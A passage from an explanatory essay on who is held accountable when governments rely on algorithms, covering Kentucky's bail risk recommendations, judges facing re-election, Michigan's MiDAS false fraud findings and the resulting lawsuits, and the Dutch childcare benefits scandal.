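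The American surveys are closer to government decisions than the puzzles are, because people expect a judge to use her own judgement, while someone who lets a substitute solve a puzzle neglects no duty. However, surveys about imaginary cases can't show what voters would do after weeks of news coverage, or what officials expect voters to do.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Officials may act as if a recommendation will protect them, whether or not it does. In Kentucky, a court employee phones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and describes the case. The judge takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must put up money to be free until trial. From March 2011, a checklist gave each defendant a risk score from 0 to 24. The Minneapolis Fed writer McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that the checklist added, for example, 7 points for a new charge while another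 case was pending and 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. The judge could be told whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the score.

In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants scored as low or moderate risk. About 90% of defendants were in these groups, but before then judges had released only 32% of them without money bail. Legislators wanted to reduce the jail population, and the method of calculating the risk scores stayed the same. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

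In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used the cut-off between moderate and high risk to measure how much the recommendation changed judges' decisions. Suppose two defendants each have a pending case (7 points), no settled local address (2), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2). That makes 13 points, or moderate risk. If one also has no proven means of support, he gets another point and becomes high risk. The two are almost equally likely to miss court or reoffend, but after June 2011 the judge received a recommendation to be lenient only for the defendant with 13 points.

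A simple comparison of these two groups would exaggerate the effect. Judges also heard the word "high" for one group and "moderate" for the other, and the defendants with 14 points were more likely to have felony convictions. But both differences existed before the law changed. Albright therefore estimated how much more often judges were lenient just below the cut-off than just above it, before and after the law. She did the same at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was identical on both sides:

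| Gap in lenient decisions at the cut-off | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 percentage points | 12.7 percentage points |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 percentage points | 9.9 percentage points |

The gap between moderate and high risk grew by 6.2 points. Some of this growth may have come from the law also requiring court staff to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. The other cut-off helps to estimate how much. The gap there rose from 7.9 to 9.9 points, which suggests that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Seeing the word "high" in the remaining cases could therefore have added only a fifth of the word's full effect to the 6.2-point growth.

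That full effect cannot have been more than about 8.1 percentage points, because four-fifths of it could not exceed the original gap of 6.5. A fifth of 8.1 is 1.6, so the recommendation itself made judges lenient in 4.6 to 6.2 more cases per 100. Judges were lenient towards 16% of defendants with 14 points, so this is an increase of roughly 30 to 40%. Albright's March 2024 draft put the increase at 50%.

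These estimates are less precise than they look. The new checklist had been in use for less than three months before the law changed, so the earlier figures are based on few cases. The change from 7.9 to 9.9 points was not statistically significant, so the 80% is uncertain too. But Albright found similar evidence in a simpler test of defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

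Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed how much blame a judge would face for a mistake. Everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a harmless person she kept in jail would have behaved well. She therefore has a reason to require money bail even from people who are unlikely to reoffend. After the law changed, a judge who released someone could point out that she had followed the legislature's recommendation.

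The results fit this explanation but do not establish it, because court records don't show why the judges were lenient. They may have respected the legislature's wishes, or found it slightly easier to agree with the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it. In a shorter summary of the research, Albright refers more cautiously to recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions". But she does show that judges were responding to more than the risk prediction, since they had usually heard that already.

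If the judges were looking for cover, the recommendation probably helped some defendants by weakening the fear of blame that had pushed judges towards jailing people. Albright also cites work by David Hausman on American immigration officers, whose release rate fell by half after their software stopped recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendations may not have caused the whole fall.

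### Judges before an election

Elections let voters punish a judge directly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. The data cover 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017, according to the paper's appendix. The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of the cases, but judges released 67% of those defendants.

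Just before the election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain, but soon afterwards they returned to their usual practice. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively.

A judge might behave like this because she expected voters to punish her for overruling the algorithm, or because she wanted to look tough on high-risk defendants. In the second case, she might have detained the same people without any recommendation. Either way, the voters' power affected the judges for a few months and apparently did little for public safety. Following the algorithm more closely all year might have worked better, since Angelova and colleagues had found that most judges did worse than the algorithm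 when they overruled it.

### Why officials might expect cover that the public does not give

Kentucky's judges might have been wrong to think the public wouldn't blame them for following an algorithm. In the American surveys, people still blamed judges who did. But a judge who knew this could still be safer following the recommendation, because her expected blame also depends on how likely the case is to become a scandal.

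Suppose journalists normally notice one in every hundred bad releases, but only one in two hundred when the judge followed a recommendation. Even if readers then blame her 9% more, she will on average receive only about 55% as much blame per bad release. The surveys could not measure this advantage because every participant read about the case.

An official's departure from the algorithm can make the news. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment, a recorded warning that anyone could quote against the prosecutors.

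Officials also answer to supervisors and disciplinary bodies, who may ask whether they followed the rules. Officials can usually defend a decision by showing that it agreed with an official recommendation. In Kentucky, the recommendation came from the legislature itself. The algorithm's advice in the American surveys had no such authority, so a judge who followed it had less of an excuse. Officials could therefore be right to expect their superiors to excuse them, even if voters would not.

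### Michigan's false fraud findings

After an automated system has harmed many people, we can see who bears the consequences. In October 2013, Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to run its unemployment benefits and look for fraud. The system sent a questionnaire to people whose claims it had flagged. If claimants did not reply, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the software determined that they had committed fraud. The state's unemployment agency could then demand the benefits back with a large penalty and interest.

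The agency also used "income spreading", dividing a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over its thirteen weeks. A woman who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost her job would seem to have earned $500 every week, so she would appear to be lying when she truthfully reported no income for the other eight. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes in a similar way.

The agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015. It later reviewed its findings and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so these figures do not fairly compare people with software. But even the findings that involved staff were unreliable.

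One of the people accused was Grant Bauserman, who had collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014 after leaving his job at a manufacturer. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He appealed in time, but in June 2015, while his appeal was still pending, the agency took his tax refund. He sued in September. Three weeks later, the agency decided that he had been eligible all along and eventually returned the money.

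The state argued that he could not claim damages because the law already gave him other remedies, such as the agency's appeal process. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It held that people can sue the state for money when the state violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create such claims. The third would have kept an older test that let courts award damages in some cases, but thought this case did not meet it.

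This ruling avoids the problem of many hands. The state has to answer for what its employees do, whether or not they were following official policy, so a claimant does not need to work out which programmer or manager caused the mistake. The judges decided only that the claim could go ahead, and had not yet decided whether Michigan had violated anyone's rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement three months later.

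Taxpayers paid the settlement, not the officials who had bought and run MiDAS. According to MIRS News, the legislature voted the $20 million in a supplementary budget. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that about 3,200 people shared it, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. MiDAS had cost $52 million.

The agency estimated that it had wrongly accused far more people than that, about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). But the settlement covered only people who had been forced to pay or had lost a tax refund without a chance to defend themselves. Karl Williams had sued alongside Bauserman, but the judges dismissed his claim because he had notified the state too late. The Court of Claims gave the settlement final approval in January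 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

### The officials behind MiDAS

In 2017, Patti Cahoo and other claimants sued three contractors and nineteen members of the agency's staff in federal court. Two years later, an appeal court let them continue with one claim, that officials had taken people's property without proper notice or a hearing. It held that officials could not use the newness of the technology as an excuse.

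The trial judge then refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everybody MiDAS had accused, which left only a few individual claims. He also dismissed the claims against all but two of the officials, Sharon Moffett-Massey, who had been the agency's director, and Stephen Geskey, who had led its policy group. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the agency had not properly told people on its forms that it was accusing them of fraud, and left a jury to consider these two officials' part in that.

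The Sixth Circuit appeal court stopped this in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) by giving both officials qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. Earlier cases clearly forbade the government to stop someone's benefits without a hearing, but the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when MiDAS generated the accusations against them. The agency took their money months or years later, after sending notices that explained how to appeal. No earlier case had established that this was unlawful, so the judges did not need to decide whether it was.

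Michigan's judges ruled in 2019 that Bauserman's time to sue began when the agency took his refund, not when it accused him, so he had not missed the deadline. In the federal case, treating the seizure as the loss helped the officials instead, because it meant the plaintiffs had been able to appeal before losing anything. But some people never saw the notices. Teddy Broe, who sued with Bauserman, said the agency had sent his to an online account he no longer used.

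The problem of many hands also protected the officials. Someone else had led the software project, and a team under another manager had drafted many of the forms. Geskey took over the policy group around the time of the launch, and Moffett-Massey became director six months later. Under the federal law that Cahoo relied on, a supervisor is responsible only for her own actions, not her staff's. Nobody had produced evidence linking the two officials to undelivered letters or badly staffed phone lines, so the judges refused to consider those problems.

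The majority criticized MiDAS, writing that it made no sense to let a computer decide whether someone had intended to commit fraud. Judge Alice Batchelder, who dissented, thought the plaintiffs had lost their property as soon as the agency found them guilty, because they then owed the money. She would have let a jury decide whether the two officials were responsible.

Cahoo had warned that officials could avoid liability by using new technology to violate the Constitution. The Sixth Circuit replied that it "would handle this case the same way even if Agency personnel" had run the whole process. If that is right, the software did not give these officials their immunity. But it may still have helped them indirectly, because a rule that requires a similar earlier case favours officials who do something new, and agencies often automate in ways no court has considered.

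### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The political consequences were much greater in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, often demanded a whole year's benefit back from parents it wrongly accused of fraud. A mistake as small as a missing payment towards the childcare bill could lead to such a demand, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The authority chose some claims to check with a scoring model that took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

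Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for benefits, resigned over the affair in December 2019. A year later, a parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. But an election was only two months away, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker. His party won the most seats, and he formed another government in January 2022.

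Dutch prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The state has immunity from prosecution for this kind of work, and they saw no sign that individual officials had committed crimes. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used information about nationality, but the money stayed within the state because both are public bodies.

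The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, but many were still waiting for a decision on losses above €30,000. The parents received far more than most of the people MiDAS had accused, but the money could not replace the homes or jobs that some parents had lost.

The resignation is limited evidence about automation. The scoring model helped choose whom to investigate, but officials demanded the repayments, under a harsh interpretation of the law that the highest administrative court accepted until 2019. The committee criticised legislators and judges as well as the tax authority. Ministers resigned at least as much because of people's actions as because of the software, though they could not keep their posts by blaming it.

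### How officials fare after ordinary mistakes

Officials also rarely face consequences for mistakes they make without software. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to represent the girl. Her family told her she was having her appendix out, and she learned the truth after she married and could not become pregnant. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that she could not sue him, because judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts.

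Most mistakes have much milder consequences than a lawsuit. If an official wrongly refuses a benefit and the claimant wins her appeal, the agency pays what it owed and the official goes on to the next file. The disability judge who went to prison had helped a lawyer commit fraud, which is very different from deciding a claim badly.

One reason to limit personal liability is that an official who might lose her house over an honest mistake would have a strong incentive to make whichever decision nobody could blame her for. Kentucky's judges seem to have done this before 2011, when they set money bail for people who were unlikely to reoffend. In a fraud department, the mistakes that embarrass managers are often payments to cheats, so the threat of punishment could lead staff to accuse more innocent people unless it also applied to false accusations.

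Automation makes it easier to impose consequences on governments as a whole. Thousands of people with similar complaints can share a lawyer, and a legislature is more likely to investigate 40,000 false accusations than one. A caseworker who wrongly accuses one person of fraud is unlikely to prompt a class action or a parliamentary inquiry, even if she demands as much money as Michigan demanded from Grant Bauserman. However, even a large group of claimants may fail to win the right to sue together, as happened in Cahoo's case.
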